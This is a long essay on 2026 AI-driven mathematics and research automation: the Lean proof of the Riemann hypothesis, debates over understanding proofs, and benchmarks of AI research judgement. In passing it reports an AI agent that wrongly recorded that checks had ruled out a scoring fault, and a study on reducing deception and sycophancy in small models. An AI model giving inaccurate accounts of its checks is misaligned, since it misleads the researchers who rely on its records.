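Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof the next day, after running several independent checking programs. Computers checked the steps, but people still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the Riemann Hypothesis.

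The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge said on 23 November that this had been a joke, and that the Lean was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles" (Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes his post). Two days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of the Lean code with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original. Claude wrote all of the new version's Lean and documentation while people gave directions and suggestions, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

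The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has since outlined the argument in 15 steps, with help from three AI systems. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea as building objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. This resembles Stepanov's trick. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ but smaller than 2¹⁰⁰ in size must be zero.

### Could Claude have done it alone?

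The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that the proof required extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. He quoted the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Marcus added that Alpöge and Claude depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that hundreds or thousands of people had built over several years. The mathematician Steven Strogatz thought Alpöge played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" (quoted in Off the Kuff, *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*).

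The best evidence for this view may be Anthropic's work in August. Sumner asked Claude to prove the same theorem without giving it any mathematics, and it failed. By its own account, all 106 ideas that had survived review up to then were known theorems, restatements of the hypothesis, numerical checks or near-tautologies. Three months later, with Alpöge choosing the direction, it succeeded. But by then OpenAI had also published its October results, and Anthropic may have had a better model and spent far more on computing. Hindustan Times points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed his prompts or his computing budget, so it's unclear exactly who did what.

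Others expect people to contribute less over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. It is harder to test whether a setting is promising than whether a proof is correct, but some events of 2026 support his view. In August the model found a productive approach while looking for something else, and in October OpenAI's models solved too many problems for people to have guided each one closely. AI has also progressed faster than people forecast. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, and in October Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050.

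Marcus is right that AI did not prove the hypothesis alone. But the evidence doesn't establish his further claim that current AI could not have done so, because Alpöge steered the work and we don't know what would have happened without him. Someone could test the claim by giving the same model everything published up to 6 October and a similar computing budget, with no mathematician in charge. A proof would refute the claim, while a failure would support it only for that model.

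The AI may not have been necessary either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of the same result by a completely different route, which he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo said it was not ready to submit. If the proof turns out to be correct, Claude's contribution to this result was mainly speed, the second of the five senses in which a thinker can be necessary.

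### Were the ideas new?

A machine that only recombines what people have published would still depend on them for new ideas. Many mathematicians had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need new ideas. Tao said in March that they were "pretty sure" it would take a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas.

The evidence so far differs from proof to proof. In "The Mathocalypse" (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI's proof uses a completely new construction. Her judgment is strong evidence because someone who has spent years on a problem knows what others have tried. But group theorists traced a key step in another AI proof to papers from 2016 and 2019, so the model either reused a known idea or rediscovered it.

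Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof used many things people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. The Riemann proof, which came within two months of it, seemed to him at first glance to use "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the Riemann proof was a deep conceptual advance and how much was existing technique. Marcus wrote that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it, but he was writing two days after its release, when hardly anyone had been able to read it.

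Claude's August paper is easier to judge because it is short and says which earlier results it uses. The two-thirds figure came from Montgomery, later mathematicians removed half of his assumption, and Enrico Bombieri had already noticed in 2000 that negative terms in a related formula count the zeros off the line. Claude's agents counted the positive terms instead and found no earlier paper that had used them in this way. The paper combines known results in a new way and connects them with one new inequality. Much of human mathematics does the same, so it would be odd to deny that the work is new. But it doesn't show that a machine can build a new theory, which the Riemann proof might do once people have worked out what is in it.

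### What people did in every case

The table shows who did each job.

| Case | Choosing the problem | Approach | Decisive step | Checking and writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | Erdős posed it and OpenAI gave it to a model | The model | The model | Outside mathematicians checked it and wrote a companion paper |
| Zeros of the zeta function (August) | Sumner asked for the full hypothesis, and Claude's agents came across the bound | Claude, from published work | Claude | Claude wrote the paper, and its agents, mathematicians and Lean checked it |
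| Navier–Stokes (September) | OpenAI, after rumours about a rival | Disputed | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI put the result into Lean |
| October release | OpenAI, from problems people had already posed | Mostly OpenAI's models | OpenAI's models | AI wrote at least some of the papers, and specialists studied the proofs afterwards |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge | Alpöge, then both | Mostly Claude | Lean and independent checkers, with no written proof at first |

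People had posed every question that the proofs answered. Nobody requested the August bound in the session that produced it, but Goldston and Suriajaya had already published the question it answers. People had also built nearly all the mathematics that the models started from, and they decided how much computing to use. They then decided when a result was ready to announce and put their names or their company's name behind it.

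People made these contributions in all five cases, but nobody tried to do without them, so we can't tell whether they were necessary. A company that wants to impress mathematicians will naturally choose problems they already care about, so the cases are weak evidence about whether an AI system could pick good problems itself.

The jobs that people skipped are more informative than the ones they did, because the proofs succeeded anyway. Nobody gave Claude an approach in August. A machine found the decisive step in at least four of the five cases, and probably most of the decisive steps in the Riemann proof as well. People didn't have to write up the argument, or understand it before announcing it. Alpöge said he was presenting the Riemann proof "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of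 math problems*, 2026).

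## Is a result that nobody understands still progress?

The Riemann proof was correct when Alpöge announced it, but nobody fully understood it yet. Whether such a result counts as progress depends on what people want from mathematics. The geometer William Thurston gave the best-known answer in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*.

One of Thurston's examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, and many mathematicians disliked the proof. Thurston thought that few of them doubted it, but that they wanted to know why four colours are enough and couldn't learn that from a long list of cases. He measured success by whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more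 clearly and effectively about math". Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, considers this measure as relevant now as it was in 1994.

Thurston had learned this partly from his own experience. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years most other people had left the subject, although plenty of good questions remained. He put much of the blame on his papers, which recorded the theorems but didn't convey how he thought about them.

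### Logical proofs and intelligible proofs

Four days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argued in *After Math* that mathematicians use "proof" for two things. A logical proof is a chain of steps that a machine can check without understanding any of them. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, explain to other experts and reuse. The two used to come together, because nobody could construct an enormous logical proof without ideas to guide the work. An AI system can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

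The two philosophers compare the Navier–Stokes result to the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that answers the question of life, the universe and everything with "42". They admit that OpenAI supplied far more than that but conclude that it hasn't really solved the problem. They are equally critical of insight without proof. Thurston once announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without complete proofs, and critics warned in 1993 that such an insight could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration" for everyone else.

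Saying that AI hasn't "really" solved the problem is partly a choice of words, since people now know an answer they didn't know in August. A proof that baffles everyone in its first week may also become clear to specialists a year later, so a verdict after four days could only be provisional.

Many mathematicians share this worry. Goedecke's *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (2026) reports that almost 5,000 of them, including 25 Fields Medal winners, have signed a declaration that describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. András Juhász of Oxford partly disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

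### Can people use what they don't understand?

Somebody who cares only about applications might shrug at all this. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, replies that understanding and usefulness can't be separated. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone with a practical problem has to turn it into a mathematical question.
2. People who lack the relevant understanding probably won't ask the question whose answer would help them most.
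3. Mathematicians who work in isolation probably won't supply the answer that the rest of the world needs either.
4. Useful answers therefore depend on understanding, which is why applied mathematics so often takes close collaboration between people with different expertise.

Cohn's cautionary example is Shinichi Mochizuki, who in 2012 posted some 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of two whole numbers and their sum. Even if the proof is valid, as Cohn assumes for the sake of argument, other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, and it has had little of the impact that such a proof should have. But several leading number theorists think it has a gap, so people may have left it alone because they didn't trust it, an obstacle that verification in Lean would have removed.

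Mathematicians use theorems whose proofs they haven't read, because a statement they can trust is useful by itself. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its proof takes up more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers. Mathematicians often cite the theorem, but very few of them know the whole proof.

A proof that experts understand can give them a method for solving other problems. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement packs spheres most densely in eight dimensions, a problem that Henry Cohn had tried to solve for years. Experts already expected this answer, so confirming it changed little. But her method was new and they could follow it, and a week later she, Cohn and three others had used it to solve the problem in 24 dimensions.

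Software engineers call it technical debt when they release code that works but will be hard to maintain, because somebody has to clean it up later. Cohn applies the term to AI-generated mathematics. In his experience, the solutions are often cryptic, badly motivated and needlessly complicated, even when they contain new and important ideas. Anyone who wants to reuse those ideas has to extract them first, and mathematicians get less credit for that than for discovering something.

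### What if machines do the understanding?

Cohn's argument shows that someone or something has to understand the mathematics, but not that it must be a person. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is sure that if mathematicians understood the ideas in OpenAI's October results, they would do many new things with them, some of practical value. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central, "unless, of course, you're happy to outsource" to AI the work of understanding and applying the ideas too.

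Suppose people did outsource both, and AI agents read one another's proofs, kept track of which methods work where, and used them to design better error-correcting codes for phones. The phones would work equally well whether or not any person could explain the codes. Cohn would ask how the phone company knew what to request. But the company could say that it wants fewer dropped calls, and a capable agent could ask questions until it had worked out the rest, as a human consultant does. So the loss in usefulness depends on how good the agents are, and it could shrink to nothing.

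Better machines don't automatically reduce the loss in human knowledge. Machines might be able to use the reason the Riemann hypothesis is true while no person knows it. A machine could explain the reason, but people would still have to learn it, and Cohn points out that nobody gains deep understanding passively. Readers have to question the ideas and rebuild them, and a good explanation only shortens this work. If people stopped making the effort, anyone who values mathematics only for its products would lose nothing, but in Thurston's view people would have given up the main purpose of the subject.

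Ng, who opposes any use of language models, builds on Thurston's view in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (2026). He proposes redefining a mathematician as someone who strives to understand human understanding of mathematics, and changing how mathematicians earn credit to match. Mathematicians would then still have work to do even if machines proved every theorem.

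### What people did with the proofs

So far, people have put several AI proofs to use quickly. About a week after the unit-distance disproof in May, mathematicians adapted its technique to another conjecture. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. It concerns two standard tasks: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Many computer scientists had assumed that the time needed must grow roughly as the square of the list's length for the first task and the cube of the number of points for the second. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowers those exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

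Researchers responded even faster to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns puzzles with *n* on/off switches and a list of rules that each mention at most three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis said that every method still takes exponential time, growing at least as fast as 2^(δ*n*) for some fixed δ above zero. In late October OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-found method that beats this bound. Other researchers posted simpler refutations within days, according to the blog of the complexity theorists Fortnow and Gasarch (2026).

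Before the end of the month, Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, had explained one of OpenAI's methods to readers who know only school algebra. They use a puzzle with three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Counting them is awkward in a large puzzle of this kind, because rules that share a switch stop it from splitting into smaller puzzles. The method gets around this:

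1. Add a dial, *T*. As it turns from 0 to 1, it gradually replaces switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule.
2. The total count now depends on the dial. In this puzzle it is 5 − 2*T*, which is a straight line.
3. At *T* = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts. They have three good settings and one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3.
4. The line's slope is −2, so going back from *T* = 1 to *T* = 0 raises the count from 3 to 5, the answer to the original puzzle.

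The method counts an easier puzzle and works backwards to the hard one. A reader can try this idea on other problems, which makes it the sort of idea that De Toffoli and Duede find lacking in a purely logical proof.

Dias and Lima also worked out when OpenAI's result would help solve a puzzle. The original paper left an unknown constant in its formula. If the constant were 3, the general guarantee would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches. By comparison, the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. They then extracted the actual constants for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch. For these puzzles, the proof guarantees a gain only when the number of switches and rules takes more than a billion binary digits to write. For methods like Anthropic's, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds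 no gain below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. It also points out that the refutation disproves a second hypothesis, which neither company's paper had mentioned.

These findings are good evidence for Cohn's view. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* said that, in theory, people could now find better algorithms in fields such as databases and computational biology. Someone who knew only that the hypothesis was false might have started looking for faster software. They would have needed to understand the proof to see that this method won't provide any.

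Computer scientists also had to work out how the refutation affected the hundreds of results that depended on the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many still hold almost unchanged if researchers instead assume a weaker hypothesis from 1990. The weaker hypothesis rules out only methods that reduce the exponent from *n* to a fixed smaller power of *n*, such as *n*^0.99. The new methods do not refute it, because they divide the exponent by something that grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*.

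None of this shows what people could have done without AI. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026), which also builds on the refutations, discloses that OpenAI's Codex helped develop parts of its arguments. Other follow-up papers may have had similar help.

The cases also come from the results that experts most wanted to understand. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) dismiss the manuscripts of the October release as "a sterile repository of dead logical artifacts". That is too strong a verdict on AI proofs in general, given how much people did with the refutations. But a few successes don't answer their underlying point that human attention is scarce. Even experts need time for a single proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen found that one of OpenAI's proofs started where his own 2016 paper had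 left off, yet he still expected to need a while to digest it.

### Proof digestion

Tao uses the same metaphor in his term "proof digestion", which means turning a correct proof into part of what mathematicians know. He divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. In the last stage, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this stage the slowest, and also the most valuable because many applications become feasible only afterwards. If AI speeds up only the early stages, he expects "proof indigestion", with correct proofs piling up faster than anyone can absorb them.

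AI already does some of the work of making proofs understandable. In First Proof, a mid-2026 test, experts refereed four AI systems' answers to ten unpublished research problems, judging the exposition as well as the mathematics. For seven of the ten, at least one answer needed no more than minor revisions. Claude later shortened the Lean code of the Riemann proof under people's direction. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper proving the Unique Games Conjecture so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". She asked OpenAI's Astra model exactly what one component of the proof guarantees, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper.

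Tao complains that AI-written mathematics tends to dwell on trivialities and hurry past the new and interesting steps. Too much polish can also do harm. When people write up a proof, the parts they found difficult usually show, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. An AI system can remove these signs and leave a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

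Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured a related weakness. A mathematician who needs the same fact several times usually proves it once, as a lemma, and refers back to it, which makes the proof shorter. Aryal found that human-written proofs in Mathlib achieved 73 per cent of the shortening possible this way, while AI-written formal proofs achieved 31 per cent. Among proofs that call no automated tools, the gap was narrower, at 86 per cent against 55 per cent. Other people often reuse good lemmas, so the difference probably affects more than the length of proofs.

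The way developers train models may explain much of this. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) points out that the most important reward in mathematics comes from the proof checker, which doesn't test whether a proof is legible. Developers could also reward clear writing, but they would need a way to score it, and how clear a text seems to readers is a poor guide to what they have learned from it.

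OpenAI asked an outside group, including the scientists who had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to explain the result on the hypothesis in their own words. Engadget reports that the group will get the academic credit for its write-ups. Tao would go further. He thinks authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even when a computer has verified the proof. That rule would have delayed some of the year's most important results, and researchers couldn't have started simplifying proofs they hadn't seen. The rule makes more sense for journals than for announcements.

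### Illusions of understanding

In the experimental sciences, a lack of understanding can do more practical damage, because no program can verify a prediction the way Lean verifies a proof. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma had died less often, but only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers caught the mistake because that model consisted of readable rules. They decided not to use a more accurate neural network on patients because they couldn't tell what similar mistakes it contained.

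Engineers can safely use a theorem without reading its proof, because it holds wherever its assumptions do. A pattern in data is less safe to use without understanding it, because it holds only while its causes stay the same, and people who don't know the causes can't tell when they have changed.

They may also believe that they understand more than they do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain step by step how the devices work. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn of three similar illusions in science. Scientists may mistake a model's accurate predictions for their own grasp of a phenomenon. They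 may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And they may treat a model as objective when it reflects the views of the people behind its data. Messeri and Crockett fear a period in which "we produce more but understand less". They based this warning on earlier research about how people think, and didn't measure what happened in laboratories that adopted AI.

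The physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues were more hopeful in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). They described three ways a machine might add to understanding. It can reveal things that people couldn't otherwise observe, as a microscope does. It can produce surprising results that inspire people to find new ideas. Or it can understand something itself, which they thought no machine had yet done. By their criteria, a machine that understands a theory should recognise its characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly, and use them in a new context. It should also be able to pass its understanding on to a human expert. In their test, which resembles Alan Turing's, a student learns a theory from either a person or a machine, and a referee tries to tell which it was from the quality of the explanations.

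Kristian González Barman and colleagues suggested a different test in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024). One of them was Henk de Regt, the philosopher whose work Krenn's team had drawn on. In their test, a person or a machine must give facts, then explanations, and then say what would change if conditions were different. The pneumonia model would have failed the last stage because it could not predict what would happen to patients with asthma if doctors stopped treating them as urgent cases.

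A machine whose ideas are too difficult for any person to learn could pass Barman's test but not Krenn's, which requires it to teach an expert. Anyone who accepts Aaronson's option of outsourcing will prefer Barman's test, since it measures what the machine can do with a theory. Krenn's test suits people who share Thurston's aim, because a machine passes only if someone understands more as a result.

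### A conference that asks for explanations

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has started asking authors to show that they understand their papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules, every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public, with their authors named. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

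Recording an explanation could show authors the gaps in what they know, as Rozenblit and Keil's task did. The recording is weaker evidence to anyone else of what an author knows, because the author can read out a script that an AI system wrote. The rules also didn't keep the number of submissions down. The two previous conferences drew about 800, and the public list for 2027 had reached 1,665 by November, although even more might have arrived without the limit.

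Questions are harder to prepare for than a video. According to Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, a group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. An interviewer can ask what would happen if one assumption of a theorem were dropped. Barman's team would ask a machine much the same question.

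## How much research can AI now carry out without people?

AI has done best in mathematics, where Lean can check a proof and nobody has to run an experiment. Research on AI itself is probably the next easiest to automate, because nearly all of the work happens on computers. It also matters most for Good's argument, in which machines design better machines.

### What AI companies measure

Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. In the third quarter, the company's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per person per day as in 2024. Both figures measure the amount of code, which is a rough guide to work done. By that measure, the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as far more work than Claude's much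 shorter version. Writing code is also only one part of research, and the other parts can still be the bottleneck.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a different measure in September, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale used, devised by the research group Epoch AI, as running from 0, with no AI involved, to 5, with no person involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its August work at level 4, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and over 90 per cent at level 3 or higher. It put none at level 5, where AI would find the problem, decide what to do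 about it, test a solution and put it into use.

So people requested and supervised even the 26 per cent of the work that Claude was estimated to lead. The estimate is also uncertain, because Anthropic's own models rated the work by reading records such as Slack messages, which may leave out the conversation in which somebody had the idea. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that no standard method exists, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

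In October, Google DeepMind checked whether its own progress was speeding up and found no significant acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of its models' abilities had kept rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

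But its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that The News International published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Things may have changed in the weeks between the two statements. They could also both be true, because a steady trend can hide a growing contribution from AI, much as the steady doubling of transistors on a chip hid a growing number of researchers.

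The 88 per cent doesn't contradict Anthropic's 26 per cent either. If an agent makes a change from a high-level instruction while an engineer supervises, Anthropic could count the work as led by AI and Google DeepMind could count it as steered by a person.

### Who decides what to try?

*Atria Dawn* (2026) gives a more detailed record of who did what in developing the AI model of the same name, which is built for research and engineering. It analyses 769 task records from 56 people who worked on the project. Almost all of their tasks involved AI. In 55.4 per cent of decisions about methods, an AI system proposed the option and a person selected it. People made the final choice in 85.5 per cent of all decisions about methods and 93.4 per cent of decisions about goals, which AI rarely proposed.

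These are the participants' own accounts, and a "final choice" might mean no more than simple approval. The developers themselves fear that people could end up as reviewers who can only say yes. In four weeks, the typical number of agent actions per human instruction rose from 11 to 28.5.

The tasks that ran into trouble are better evidence that people mattered. In 76 per cent of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, a person got the work moving again, usually by supplying missing information or working out what was wrong. People rarely took over the work. The agents also needed similar help on later tasks, because what they learned from a failure stayed in that session or its records, while the researcher remembered it. Some of the agents might eventually have recovered without help, but nobody tested this.

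### Choosing experiments

Company records make it hard to separate skill at carrying out research from research judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated them by splitting each task between two AI systems. The Researcher decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, but can't run any code for them. The Coder carries out the experiments the Researcher describes. The Coder is the same model every time, so differences in the results should come mostly from the Researchers' judgement.

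Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. Each Researcher had 40 hours on one high-end AI chip and saw a score for each attempt. The 24 human experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked through the same Coder and had no AI help with designing experiments or interpreting them. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt set the standard for comparison:

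compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needs to reach it

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, which means it needed roughly 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably ahead, but by an uncertain amount. It was also cheaper, at about $282 a run against $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

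Models have become much faster at reaching a good result, but the quality of their final results has grown more slowly. Measured against the expert's score, quality has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of a recent acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, and most of the experts' combined known methods. The tasks evidently rewarded skilful use of existing ideas, so we can learn little from them about whether people or machines are better at inventing new ones.

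The experts did have one clear advantage. The strongest of them first measured how much a score varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check that a gain was real.

Jaffe and Sherburn also made harder versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher saw no scores and didn't know exactly how they would be calculated. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts worked only on the original versions and might also have done worse on the harder ones. But much real research resembles the harder versions, because researchers have to decide for themselves what would count as progress.

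### Choosing between plans

Researchers often have to commit months of work to a plan before they can score the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. On the final test of 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher and 50 per cent for a coin toss. The margin of error for each model was about ten percentage points, so even 60 per cent could be luck.

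Newer models have not done better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

The human figure also needs care. The researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before they talked. Agreement reached 77 per cent after Baig and colleagues kept only the ratings that people were confident of after discussion, and only pairs whose scores were far apart. Nobody carried out the proposals to find out which were better. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong also objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable did little reasoning and couldn't search the web, so both may have performed below their best.

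*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on decisions from real research projects. Over six months, senior researchers supervised AI agents on 26 projects in fields such as robotics, applied mathematics and biological imaging, and stepped in when they thought an agent was making a mistake. Sun and colleagues turned 248 of these interventions into test questions. For each question, a model gets the project's records up to that point and has to choose between the agent's original plan and the corrected one.

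In one project, a small language model scored zero on several programming tests. The AI agent planned to try a bigger model, but the senior researcher kept the small one. A later check showed that the scoring program had failed to extract the model's answers, a fault that switching to a bigger model would not have fixed.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the models, choosing the corrected plan 63.5 per cent of the time at its highest-scoring setting. Thirteen doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who were new to the projects and could consult an AI assistant, chose it 73.4 per cent of the time. In the main comparison, four of the five models scored below 50 per cent. They did better when they saw the two plans without the project's records, apparently because the original agent's mistaken explanations in those records misled them. In the programming example, the agent had wrongly noted that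 earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault.

Sun and colleagues kept almost only those questions on which models' answers had varied. The wrong option was always a plan written by an AI system, so a model that shares that system's habits will tend to pick it. A score below 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a model's research decisions are generally worse than random choices. The test also leaves out cases where the agent was right and the senior researcher was wrong. It is good for finding mistakes that models share, but it can't show how their judgement compares with people's across a whole project.

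### Why do models win one test and fail another?

AI safety research also includes a success from the same company and month as TASTE. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could test a method by trying it and measuring how often the bad behaviour still occurred, so nobody had to judge it from a written description.

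| Test | What the AI did | What decided the score | Feedback along the way | Best AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Chose and interpreted experiments | Measured performance | A score for each attempt | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert | 1 (the standard) |
| Automated alignment researchers | Found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour | Measured rate of the behaviour | Measurements of each method | Beat the researchers' ideas | Ideas from 28 researchers |
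| SciPivot | Chose between an agent's plan and a correction | The correction and later evidence | None | 63.5% | 73.4% |
| TASTE | Chose the better of two proposals | Researchers' opinions | None | 60% | 77% (estimated) |

Feedback probably explains much of this pattern. In TasteVal, a poor choice wastes a few hours of chip time and shows up in the next score, so a Researcher can begin with a mediocre plan and end with a good one. In TASTE and SciPivot, a model never learns whether its answer was right. Developers face the same difficulty when they train models, because a safety proposal can take months to score.

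People got no feedback during these tests either, yet they did better. They had probably learned from their own earlier projects, including the kinds of failure that papers leave out. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) quotes the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who attribute models' overconfidence in existing methods to the absence of such failures from the literature.

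A clear standard may matter as much as quick feedback. For *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. AI systems and doctoral students then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which were which. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so the models had no feedback, but graders usually preferred the study designs of models released since January 2026 to Snyder's. GPT-4's designs won only 9 per cent of comparisons. Graders still mostly preferred Snyder's research questions.

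Political scientists broadly agree on what makes a design convincing. One example is a natural experiment, in which some event happens to affect one group of places but not a similar group. A model can learn this from textbooks. But the human graders in Hall and Myers's test didn't consistently agree about which questions were valuable, so a model had no clear standard to meet. TASTE has the same problem. SciPivot is stronger evidence of a real weakness, because later work in the projects often showed that the original plan was based on a mistake. The weakness may not last, since Sun and colleagues suggest training models on their pairs of plans.

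### Calculations and proteins

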